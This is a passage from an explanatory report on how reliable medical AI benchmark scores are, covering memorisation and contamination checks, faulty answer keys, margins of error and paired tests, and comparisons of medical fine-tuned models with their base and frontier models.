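The doubling of the gap in free response matters less than it seems to, because multiple-choice scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. In odds (right answers per wrong answer), the models do 1.79 times as well on rebuilt questions in multiple choice and 1.81 times as well in free response. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge in their supplement that the doubling disappears when measured this way.

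### What the controls found

The supplement contains several checks on the reconstruction test. The control with newly written questions, mentioned in the main text, tested the judge rather than the models' ability to rebuild questions they couldn't have seen. A model outside the study wrote paraphrases of 120 benchmark questions, and short questions on the same or a different fact. The judge accepted 119 of the 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. On a larger set that included harder cases, it agreed with another language model's independent ratings 93.3% of the time.

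So the judge can usually tell whether two questions test the same thing, but that doesn't show whether the models rebuilt the test questions from memory. Checking this would have required measuring how often the models could rebuild questions written after their training. If Qwen 3.7 Plus could rebuild 25% of those too, its 26.8% on the test questions would be no evidence that it had seen them. If it could rebuild only 5%, most of the 26.8% would probably come from memory.

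In a second, more informative check, Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and another ten as not really testing the same thing as the original. It found no distinctive details of the originals in either run. However, the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told not to invent patient details, which would also have discouraged them from including remembered ones.

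For the third check, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the models that could rebuild a given question with those that couldn't. If a model's own memory of a question helped it answer, the first group should be right more often. The first group's odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high, which could easily be chance. The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to come from differences between questions rather than from what particular models remember.

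This is the strongest evidence against a large effect of memory, but comparing the models with one another can't detect a benefit they all share. They were all trained on much of the same internet text, so if a question and its answer appear on hundreds of pages, every model may have memorized it, including those that fail to rebuild it.

### New questions and splits by date

New questions, like those in BioASQ's live rounds, avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues had physicians write 100 questions on guideline changes from 2025. Their agent scored 73.0% on these questions and averaged 75.1% on four benchmarks. They conclude that this rules out inflation from memorisation.

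One hundred questions are too few to support that conclusion. The margin of error is about nine points, so the agent's true score on such questions could be as low as 64%, 11 points below its benchmark average. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. The agent searches clinical guidelines before answering, so it could look up the changes.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues' results on the Spanish specialist exams are more convincing, because the models came out before candidates sat the exams. The best model scored 94.8% without having seen the questions, which makes it hard to argue that scores near 95% depend on memorised questions. However, exam writers may reuse old material, and nobody knows how the exams' difficulty compares with MedQA's, so the result doesn't show how much contamination inflates MedQA scores.

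Another approach is to compare scores on older and newer questions. MedQA dates from 2020, while the MedBullets benchmark uses questions posted since April 2022. All twelve of the main models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested did worse on MedBullets, by ten points on average. Contamination could explain this gap.

The dates don't support that reading. The oldest model in the study came out in July 2024, so all of them could have seen both sets in training. The models also rebuilt MedBullets questions about as often as MedQA questions (29.4% and 30.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus), which gives no sign that the newer MedBullets questions were less familiar. Difficulty is a better explanation, because MedBullets leaves out questions in the style of the first USMLE step, and more of its questions call for reasoning, according to Thapa and colleagues' classifier.

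Splitting questions by date shows how much exposure raises a model's score only if the split falls at the end of the model's training and the questions on either side are equally hard. A tester could check the difficulty using people's scores, or those of an older model that had seen neither set. The rise from exposure would then be the newer model's drop in score from old to new questions, minus the drop for the people or the older model.

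### Do models forget what they have seen?

A question that appears once among trillions of words of training data may have no lasting effect on a model. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained small language models from scratch, inserted some benchmark questions into the training data 4 to 144 times, and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. The questions came from seven general benchmarks, not from MedQA, PubMedQA or BioASQ.

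They measured training length against the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each of a model's parameters. Recent models usually get far more than that. At the recommended length, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52.1% on questions it hadn't seen, 67.6% on those it had seen four times, and 95.4% on those it had seen 144 times.

Longer training removed this advantage. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a model with 124 million parameters and then continued with new text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the model was no more accurate on the inserted questions than on questions that had not been inserted, even for those repeated 144 times. When they instead continued with the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting evidently depends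 on new text.

They also worked with OLMo-7B, a larger open model that was partway through its training. Inserting four benchmarks four times each raised its scores by 17 points on average. The researchers then continued for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of that gain disappeared, leaving

17 × (1 − 0.87) ≈ 2.2 points

Weight decay can contribute to this forgetting. At each training step, the training program shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly before adding what the latest text has taught it. After *T* steps, the share of an earlier update that is still directly present is

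(1 − *γ*₁*λ*) × (1 − *γ*₂*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*_T*λ*)

where *γ* is the size of each step (the learning rate) and *λ* is the strength of the decay. If *γ* is 0.0003 and *λ* is 0.1 throughout, only about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster still. From the published settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

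Models forget MedQA less easily than this suggests. Copies and explanations of its questions are scattered across the internet, so they may appear throughout a model's training, and the models in the experiments retained most when repetitions were spread out. Larger models also need more new text before they forget. Most importantly, developers fine-tune on exam questions at the end of training, which leaves little further training in which the model could forget them. Li and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, medical models still retained up to 87% of the text they had memorised in a second round of pretraining. This is consistent with the OLMo-7B result because fine-tuning usually involves far less new text than the main training.

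### How many points does exposure add?

A first estimate takes the reconstruction results at face value. If the strongest models have seen 25% of the questions and seeing a question adds 7.4 points, then

rise = 0.25 × 7.4 ≈ 1.9 points

The 7.4 is an average over all twelve models, whereas the 25% applies to the best two. Using each model's own figures gives a somewhat lower estimate for the leaders:

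| Model | Share rebuilt | Gap, multiple choice | Estimated rise | Gap, free response | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 6.0 points | 1.6 points | 10.0 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 4.7 points | 1.2 points | 10.9 points | 2.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 4.2 points | 0.9 points | 13.6 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 11.6 points | 1.8 points | 19.9 points | 3.1 points |
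| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 12.9 points | 1.2 points | 14.3 points | 1.3 points |

Each estimated rise is also the difference between a model's overall score and its score on the questions it couldn't rebuild. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, scored 89.8% overall and 88.6% on those questions.

The true figure would be smaller if the models inferred most questions rather than recalling them, as the check of 120 reconstructions suggests, or if the gap mostly reflects question difficulty. If both are true, this method gives almost no evidence of a rise.

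It would be larger if the models had seen many questions they can't rebuild. There is good reason to suspect this, because even models trained on MedQA questions rarely reproduce the missing text in completion tests. If a model has seen every question, *c* is 1 and there are no unseen questions to compare with, so the gap between rebuilt and other questions gives no information about *d*.

Even so, *d* has a limit, because memory can only help on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy without exposure, and memory corrects a share *m* of its errors on questions it has seen, then

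observed score = *a* + *c* × *m* × (1 − *a*)

If GPT-5.6 Luna had seen all of MedQA and memory corrected half of the errors it would otherwise make, its score without exposure would be 89.4% instead of 94.7%, a difference of 5.3 points. If it had seen only a quarter of the questions, the difference would be 0.8 points. Half is a high estimate for a model that can almost never recite a question, so five points is closer to an upper limit than to a likely value. OLMo-7B's remaining gain of about two points, from four exposures to every question, is a more plausible estimate, though it comes from a different kind of model and different benchmarks.

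A weaker model makes more errors that memorized answers could correct, so the same exposure could add more to its score. The increase also differs between models when one developer has trained on more exam material than another, which matters when comparing their scores. Exposure of this size can't explain the climb from 37% to 95% since 2020, but it could easily reverse the order of GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 0.2 points apart on MedQA.

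## How many answer keys are wrong, and which score differences mean anything?

When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a mark for answering correctly. In a 2026 check of four medical benchmarks, a language model flagged 125 of 3,076 keyed answers (about 4%) as doubtful, but only 22 of those as plainly wrong. So few errors hardly matter when one model leads another by ten points. When the lead is a point or less, as it is among the best models on MedQA, faulty keys and chance can determine which model ranks first.

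### Doctors relabel the MedQA questions

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models that Google built from its general Gemini models. Google's researchers asked board-certified primary care physicians in the United States to relabel the whole MedQA test split to find questions that refer to a missing figure or plot, have a wrong answer key, or have more than one correct answer.

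Doctors don't always agree on which questions are faulty, so the result depends partly on who checks them. To allow for this, the researchers resampled committees of three raters 1,000 times. Removing questions with wrong answer keys changed Med-Gemini's accuracy more than removing the other faulty questions did.

This is what one would expect from a good model. If its score is *s*, and it matches the key on a share *q* of the faulty questions, then removing these questions, a share *e* of the test, gives

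new score = (*s* − *e* × *q*) / (1 − *e*)

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test where 3% of the questions have wrong keys. A model that usually gives the medically correct answer will match few of those keys, perhaps 10%, so removing the questions raises its score to 92.5%. If the 3% are instead missing a figure, the model may still answer 80% of them correctly from the rest of the stem, and removing them raises its score only to 90.3%.

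A question can also lack information and still have a clear answer. One MedQA question in the paper describes a 20-year-old woman with heavy periods who has always bruised easily, as her mother does. Her partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how fast blood clots, is 43 seconds, but the question gives no normal range. A web page that Med-Gemini's search retrieved gives 30 to 40 seconds for one version of the test and 60 to 70 for another, so her clotting is slow by the first range but not by the second. The correct choice, the inherited bleeding disorder von Willebrand disease, fits both interpretations because patients with it can have a normal result. A strict reviewer might still reject the question for omitting the range.

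### Questions that every model misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal approached the problem from the other side, by counting the questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong.

| Benchmark | All twelve wrong | Some right, some wrong | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 172 | 286 |
| MedMCQA | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 557 | 395 |
| MedBullets | 5 of 303 (1.7%) | 199 | 99 |
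| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 593 | 668 |
| Total | 107 of 3,076 (3.5%) | 1,521 | 1,448 |

On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer. If the models had been guessing among the choices other than the key, this would have happened on only about 20. The models may agree because the key is wrong and their answer is correct, or because they share a misconception that makes a well-written distractor seem right.

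Some of the questions are clearly defective. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, a typo garbled the keyed answer, leaving no properly worded correct choice. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. Two of that question's choices are also cut off partway through. Many of the PubMedQA cases involve the disputed "maybe" label.

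Few MedQA answer keys look wrong by this measure. Qwen 3.7 Plus missed 68 questions, only 12 of which every other model also missed. Removing those 12 would raise Qwen's score from 94.7% to 95.6%.

However, this count probably misses many wrong keys, because a single match by any of the twelve models takes a question off the list. If each model had a 10% chance of matching a wrong key, through a mistake or from memory, then at least one of the twelve would match it

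1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

of the time. (Models make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.) Some of the other 56 questions that Qwen missed may therefore have wrong keys as well.

### A language model audits the keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 keys. These were the keys to the 107 questions that every model missed, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model got right. Claude saw the question, the choices and the key, but not the models' answers or which group the question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined the 136 keys Claude had flagged and upheld 125 of the flags.

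| Group | Audited | Doubtful | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the doubtful questions have a defensible key, but a model can lose the mark with an answer that is just as defensible.

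No clinician checked these verdicts. Claude learned from much of the same text as the twelve models, so it may share their misconceptions and take a correct key for a wrong one. The 60 control questions can't rule this out. An auditor that always sided with the other models would accept those keys too, since all twelve models had matched them. Better evidence of independence is that 42 of the 107 keys that every model had rejected survived the audit. (Seeing the key may have made Claude more inclined to accept it.)

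The audit could also have missed faulty keys. It found none among 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model got right, but up to about 5% of the 1,448, or about 70 questions, could still have faulty keys. Claude also did not examine any of the 1,076 questions on which the four leading models gave the same answer but only some of the twelve models matched the key. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than 125.

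The veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the LLM judge's verdicts could also flag suspicious answer keys, and flagged two. That is 4%, the same share as in the audit, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a test of clinical calculations whose labels came partly from a language model. An independent recalculation found that at least 286 of the 1,047 test labels (27%) were either outside the permitted error or impossible to compute. On 50 questions that physicians worked through, their answers agreed with 10 of the original labels and 37 of the recalculated ones. Even the recalculated labels often differed from the physicians' answers, which is a reason not to treat automated corrections as final. MedQA's keys come from exam-preparation sites, so there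 is no reason to expect 27% of them to be wrong.

### Do faulty keys change the ranking?

Removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order of the twelve models almost unchanged. The stable order is only partly reassuring, because every model had missed 65 of those questions, so only removing the other 60 could have changed it.

The one change was between DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, which had tied at 86.83% over the four benchmarks, with 2,671 correct answers each. Without the doubtful questions, V4 Flash led by 89.87% to 89.56%. These percentages imply that V4 Pro had matched about 28 of the 60 doubtful keys and V4 Flash about 19, so the tie depended partly on V4 Pro matching more keys that may be wrong.

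In general, if a share *e* of the keys is faulty and one model matches them more often than another by *d* points, the first model gains

unearned lead = *e* × *d*

If 4% of the answer keys are wrong and two models' accuracy on those questions differs by 25 points, those questions alone give one model a one-point lead on the whole test. A model that had memorised the published answers could gain this much over one that worked out the answers from medical knowledge.

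Nananukul and Kejriwal write that the 107 questions limit scores to about 96.5%. That would be true only if all 107 keys were wrong and future models also chose different answers. But the auditor accepted 42 of the keys, and a better model could get those questions right. A model can also score above the limit by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

### How much of a score is chance?

Even with a perfect key, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample of all those the examiners might have written, the 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is approximately

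margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 94.7% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, this gives

1.96 × √(0.947 × 0.053 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points either way. For 80% on PubMedQA's 500 test questions the margin is 3.5 points, and for 90% on the set of 140 BioASQ questions it is 5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which questions were sampled. It doesn't include errors in the answer key or score gains from earlier exposure to the questions, and making the test longer doesn't reduce either one.

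The gap between two models has a larger margin than either score, because both scores vary. If the models took separate tests, the margin for the gap would be

√(margin₁² + margin₂²)

The table applies this formula to some published results.

| Test | Scores | Gap in questions | Gap in points | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Qwen 3.7 Plus 94.7%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 94.0% | 9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
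| MedQA | Qwen 3.7 Plus 94.7%, Qwen 3.5 9B 91.9% | 35 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| MedQA | Med-PaLM 2 86.5%, GPT-4 86.1% | 5 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen 3.7 Plus 81.6%, GPT-5.6 Luna 78.0% | 18 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen 3.7 Plus 81.6%, GPT-OSS 20B 75.0% | 33 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

By this standard, the top four models' MedQA scores are too close to rank them, and so were Med-PaLM 2's and GPT-4's in 2023, but Qwen 3.7 Plus is measurably better at MedQA questions than its nine-billion-parameter relative. On PubMedQA, only gaps of about five points or more are meaningful. Some researchers use sets of only 100 MedQA questions, which give even less precise scores. The margin of error on such a set is more than five points at a score of 92%, so Afrasyab's 2026 scores of 92% to 96% for four frontier models are too close to rank them.

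A large gap also means less if someone picked it out after seeing the results. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, four or five pairs on average would show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The last row of the table compares the best model on PubMedQA with one of the worst, so some of this caution applies to it.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested voting by every possible committee of their twelve models. The best committee, with four members, scored 89.4% across the four benchmarks, 1.1 points above the best single model. But there are 495 possible committees of four alone, and they chose the winner using the same questions on which they scored it. They acknowledge that this makes 89.4% an upper limit on what anyone could achieve by choosing a committee in advance.

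### Comparing models on the same questions

The margins in the table are usually too wide for comparing two models, because both models answered the same questions. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change.

A paired test uses this by ignoring every question that both models got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the first model got right and *c* the number that only the second got right. The gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, and its margin is approximately

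margin for the gap = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

The fewer questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, the smaller the score gap a test can detect. McNemar's test, the standard method, calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each of these questions were equally likely to favour either model.

Qwen 3.7 Plus got nine more MedQA questions right than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the two published scores don't show how many questions only one of them got right. If there were 17, split 13 to 4 in Qwen's favor, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. If there were 61, split 35 to 26, it would occur about 30% of the time.

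In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the best single model scored 88.3% on the 3,076 questions, and a majority vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate tests, the difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. A paired analysis, which compares the two question by question, halves that margin to 0.8 points. The resulting range runs from a 1.1-point lead for the single model to a 0.5-point lead for the vote.

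Nananukul and Kejriwal judged the four leading models by a different method, calling them unseparated because their confidence intervals overlap. Overlap isn't a proper test, because two intervals can overlap even when a paired test would find a clear difference. Anyone can run a paired test on these models, since Nananukul and Kejriwal released every model's answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* also gives results for 13 models on each of 1,000 questions. Readers can't run a paired test when developers publish only a percentage.

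### The perfect score of September 2026

In September 2026 the medical search company OpenEvidence said its Darwin model was the first to get a perfect score on MedQA. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* repeats the claim without giving the number of questions. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that there were 660, about half as many as in MedQA's English test split.

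The company made a different claim in August 2025, when it announced a score of 100% on the USMLE itself. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* doesn't identify the questions behind that result. Discoveries in Health Policy's *OpenEvidence (AI for Docs) Gets 100% on US Medical Licensing Exam* (2025), a blog post about the company's press release, doesn't either.

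TechTarget also gives the percentages that three general models scored on the 660 questions. The error counts below are calculated from those percentages. Because Darwin made no errors, whenever only one of Darwin and another model was right, it was Darwin, so the error counts are enough to run McNemar's test.

| Model | Score | Errors | Chance of so uneven a split with Darwin if the two were equally good |
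|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 3% |

Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 is therefore no evidence that it is the better model. The usual margin formula fails for a perfect score, because it gives zero. An exact calculation asks which error rate *x* would still produce 660 correct answers in a row 5% of the time:

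(1 − *x*)⁶⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *x* ≈ 0.45%

Darwin could thus still miss about one in 220 questions of the same kind.

It is harder to explain how any model could match every key if some keys are wrong. A random half of the MedQA test split would contain about six of the 12 questions that all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 7,000. Claude Fable 5 made only two errors, so it too would have had to match several keys that those twelve models missed.

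OpenEvidence may have used a filtered set without the faulty questions, or a corrected key. Alternatively, the 12 keys may be mostly right, and the newest models good enough to answer those questions correctly. A model could also match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the question writer, by reproducing the published answer from its training data, or by finding it in a search. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare explains how the company chose the 660 questions, whether anyone had changed the key, or whether Darwin could search while answering. The near-perfect scores of three competitors make a filtered set or a corrected key more likely than the other explanations, but they don't prove it.

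Filtering can be good practice if doctors remove faulty questions without knowing how the models answered. But it inflates scores if the developer removes questions because leading models disagree with the key, since some of those questions are hard and have correct keys. Darwin's 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult ten-choice questions, leaves far more room for a better model to score higher.

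## Are fine-tuned medical models better or worse than frontier models?

In most independent tests, the best frontier models score higher than fine-tuned medical models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal ran MedQA in September 2026, MedGemma 27B, the larger of two open medical models from Google, scored 92.0%, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.7%. These results don't show whether medical training helps, because medical models are usually smaller and start from older general models. Comparing a medical model with its base model, the general model its developers started from, is a better test. Medical models from 2023 and 2024 rarely beat their base models. Those from 2025 and 2026 usually do, though some of their gain on MedQA probably comes from training on exam questions.

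### What makes a comparison unfair?

Two scores are comparable only if both models worked under similar conditions, and they often don't. These are the most common differences:

| Difference | Who usually gains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained one model on MedQA's training split | The medical model | It has practised on the same kind of question |
| Researchers chose the prompt by trying it on one model | That model, usually the medical one | Models react differently to the same wording |
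| The scoring script accepts only one answer format | The general model | Medical models ignore the format more often |
| One system can search the web | The system with search | It can look up facts, and sometimes the question itself |
| One model reasons longer or answers several times | That model | Extra steps and attempts correct some errors |
| One model is newer | The newer model, usually the general one | It has better training overall, and copies of the test have had more time to reach its training data |

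These differences don't reliably cancel out, and one alone can be as large as the effect of medical training. For example, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B led its base model by about nine points, but most of that lead disappeared when Thapa and colleagues asked the base model to reason step by step.

It isn't always clear which side gains, either. Outsiders can't tell, for instance, whether GPT-5.6 Luna practised on MedQA's training questions too.

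Whether a comparison is fair also depends on its purpose. A hospital choosing a product can reasonably compare whole systems, including their search tools. A developer who wants to know whether medical training is worth its cost has to compare models that differ only in that training.

### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 were almost level on MedQA in 2023, at 86.5% and 86.1%. Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* For each test question, Medprompt finds similar questions in MedQA's training split and adds them to the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers several times with the choices in different orders, and Medprompt takes the most frequent answer as final. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without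 medical fine-tuning, which is 47 more correct answers than Med-PaLM 2 gave.

Medprompt uses MedQA's training questions as examples in the prompt, not as training data. The result shows that a general model could overtake a medical one if researchers put enough work into the prompt. Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 had different base models, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from Google's medical training.

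### Seven medical models and their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical language models with its base model. The comparison used 13 question sets: MedQA with four and with five choices, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine subjects from MMLU. Most of the medical models had received further training on PubMed articles or clinical guidelines.

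The researchers chose each model's prompt separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples on validation questions and keeping the best. They then calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models on the same test questions and resampled those questions 10,000 times. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Setting | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
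|---|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples, free to write any answer | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Three worked examples, letters only | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| No examples, letters only | 16.9% | 68.6% | 14.5% |

In the letters-only settings, the model could output only the letter of a choice. This cut the medical models' losses from 38.2% to 14.7% but hardly changed their wins. Many of the losses therefore seem to come from failing to give a clear answer in the expected form rather than from worse medical knowledge. Such failures matter to someone using the model, but a more tolerant scoring script could remove much of their effect on the scores.

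The percentages also combine models with very different results. Jeong and colleagues left out one model's MedQA results because its developers had trained it on MedQA questions, so the first row covers 89 comparisons. The medical models won about 11 of these, with six wins from BioMistral-7B and four from OpenBioLLM-70B. Two other small models, Meditron-7B and BioMedGPT-LM-7B, had 22 of the 34 losses. Only BioMistral had more wins than losses both with and without worked examples, and its base model, an early Mistral 7B, was weak.

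Jeong and colleagues also showed that an unfair method could have given the opposite result. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. That figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the base model the same prompt, and counted any lead as a win. Counting any lead as a win has a large effect by itself because it almost eliminates ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. The one-sided prompt would then explain roughly the remaining rise from 50% to 70%.

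The large share of ties is weaker evidence against medical training than it seems. Nine of the 13 sets are single MMLU subjects, some with only about 100 questions. If two models differ on 20 of 100 questions, the margin for the gap is

1.96 × √20 / 100 ≈ 8.8 points

The study would usually count a medical model that was truly five points better as a tie. It can therefore rule out large, consistent gains, but not modest ones.

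Exam questions might be a poor test of the benefits of medical training, so *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an extended version of the study, added questions about clinical notes. Without worked examples, the ten medical models won 28% of comparisons on these questions, tied 36% and lost 36%. They won more often than on exam questions, but only three of the ten won more often than they lost.

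Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material, since PubMed is common in general training data. This would explain why further training on it added little. The explanation applies less to other kinds of medical training, such as training on exam questions with feedback.

### What did MedGemma gain?

Google used that kind of training for MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the training data included 9,275 questions from MedQA, 182,806 from MedMCQA, and about 200,000 new ones that a larger model generated, each from five examples. Google trained MedGemma on all of these by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each next token. The report's table of training data also lists the real exam questions under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model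 for good answers.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MMLU, mean of seven medical subjects | 63.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

The gains are largest on MedQA and MedMCQA, the two exams that supplied most of the real practice questions. The table of training data lists no MMLU questions, and there both models gained only about five points. A model with a higher starting score has less room to improve, so it is fairer to ask what share of the base model's errors disappeared. For the 27B model, the net reduction was

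MedQA: (87.7 − 74.9) / (100 − 74.9) ≈ 51%

MMLU: (85.2 − 80.2) / (100 − 80.2) ≈ 25%

For the 4B model, medical training removed 28% of the errors on MedQA and 13% on the less familiar MMLU questions. About half of the gain on MedQA may therefore come from practice with that exam. This estimate is rough, because the MMLU subjects may leave less room for improvement. On virology, for instance, even OpenAI's o3 scored only 56%.

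MedXpertQA is the cleanest of these tests, since Google used none of its questions in training. MedGemma 4B's 14.2% is only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing. MedGemma 27B's ten-point gain is much better evidence that medical training carries over to new questions. However, the main results table lists "test-time scaling" (extra computation while answering) for MedGemma 27B but not for Gemma 3, so some of the larger model's gain may come from longer reasoning.

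A separate problem is that MedGemma may have been trained on PubMedQA's test questions. The report says the training questions came from the training splits, but its table lists 1,000 for PubMedQA, which is the size of the whole labelled set, including the 500 test questions. The figure may just be a loose description of the dataset, and a gain of three to five points doesn't suggest that MedGemma memorised the answers. But the PubMedQA scores can't be treated as uncontaminated until Google clarifies the count.

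MedXpertQA also separates MedGemma from frontier models much more clearly than MedQA does. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B scored 87.7% and o3 scored 93.3%, a gap of 5.6 points. On MedXpertQA's text questions, MedGemma scored 25.7% and o3 scored 54.6%, a gap of about 29 points.

### Newer medical models in Medmarks

Warner and colleagues disagree with the conclusion that medical training adds little. They compared six recent medical models with general ones on the 19 benchmarks in Medmarks that a program can score. They left out most older medical models, which they considered outdated. Their main measure is a win rate, which summarises how often a model beats the others across the benchmarks, so the figures below are not accuracies.

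| Medical model | Base model | Win rate of base model | Win rate of medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

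Five of the six fine-tuned models did better than their base models. MedGemma's gains are the most convincing. Warner and colleagues report that they hold on most of the benchmarks, including ones with no training questions, so training on MedQA can't be the only cause.

Two of the other results are less certain. Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before answering and its base model doesn't, so its gain could come from reasoning training. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of similar size, did slightly better than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. For AntAngelMed, a different table in the same paper lists win rates of 0.489 for the medical model and 0.487 for its base, which would make the gain almost zero.

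MedGemma 4B 1.5 did no better than its predecessor. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more medical training data and additional specialist models to learn from, but much of the new data is images, such as 605,732 chest X-ray examples from India. Text-only benchmarks would not measure most of what a model can learn from such data.

Three factors can explain why this study's results differ from those of Jeong and colleagues. The older medical models were mostly trained on more medical text, whereas Google trained MedGemma to answer questions. Warner and colleagues' more tolerant scoring script also helps medical models. Finally, a win rate can rise through many small leads that Jeong and colleagues would have counted as ties.

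Even in Medmarks, frontier models scored highest on the benchmarks that a program can grade. The top five were Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.663), GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (0.624). The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth.

On open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions, Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568, third of twelve models, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 but ahead of its own base model (0.516), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). Medical training may therefore help more with writing useful answers than with answering multiple-choice questions. However, language models graded these tasks, and GPT-5 mini was a judge for nearly all of them, which might have favoured the two GPT models.

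### Does medical training make models depend on the choices?

When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer choices, the scores of the two MedGemma models fell the most, by 40.0 points for the 4B model and 37.6 for the 27B. They take this as a sign that models with medical training rely more on the choices.

The evidence for this is thin. Both models belong to one family with one training recipe, so they are closer to one example than to two. Qwen 3.5 9B, a general model, lost 36.8 points, almost as many as MedGemma 27B. The size of the effect also differs between benchmarks:

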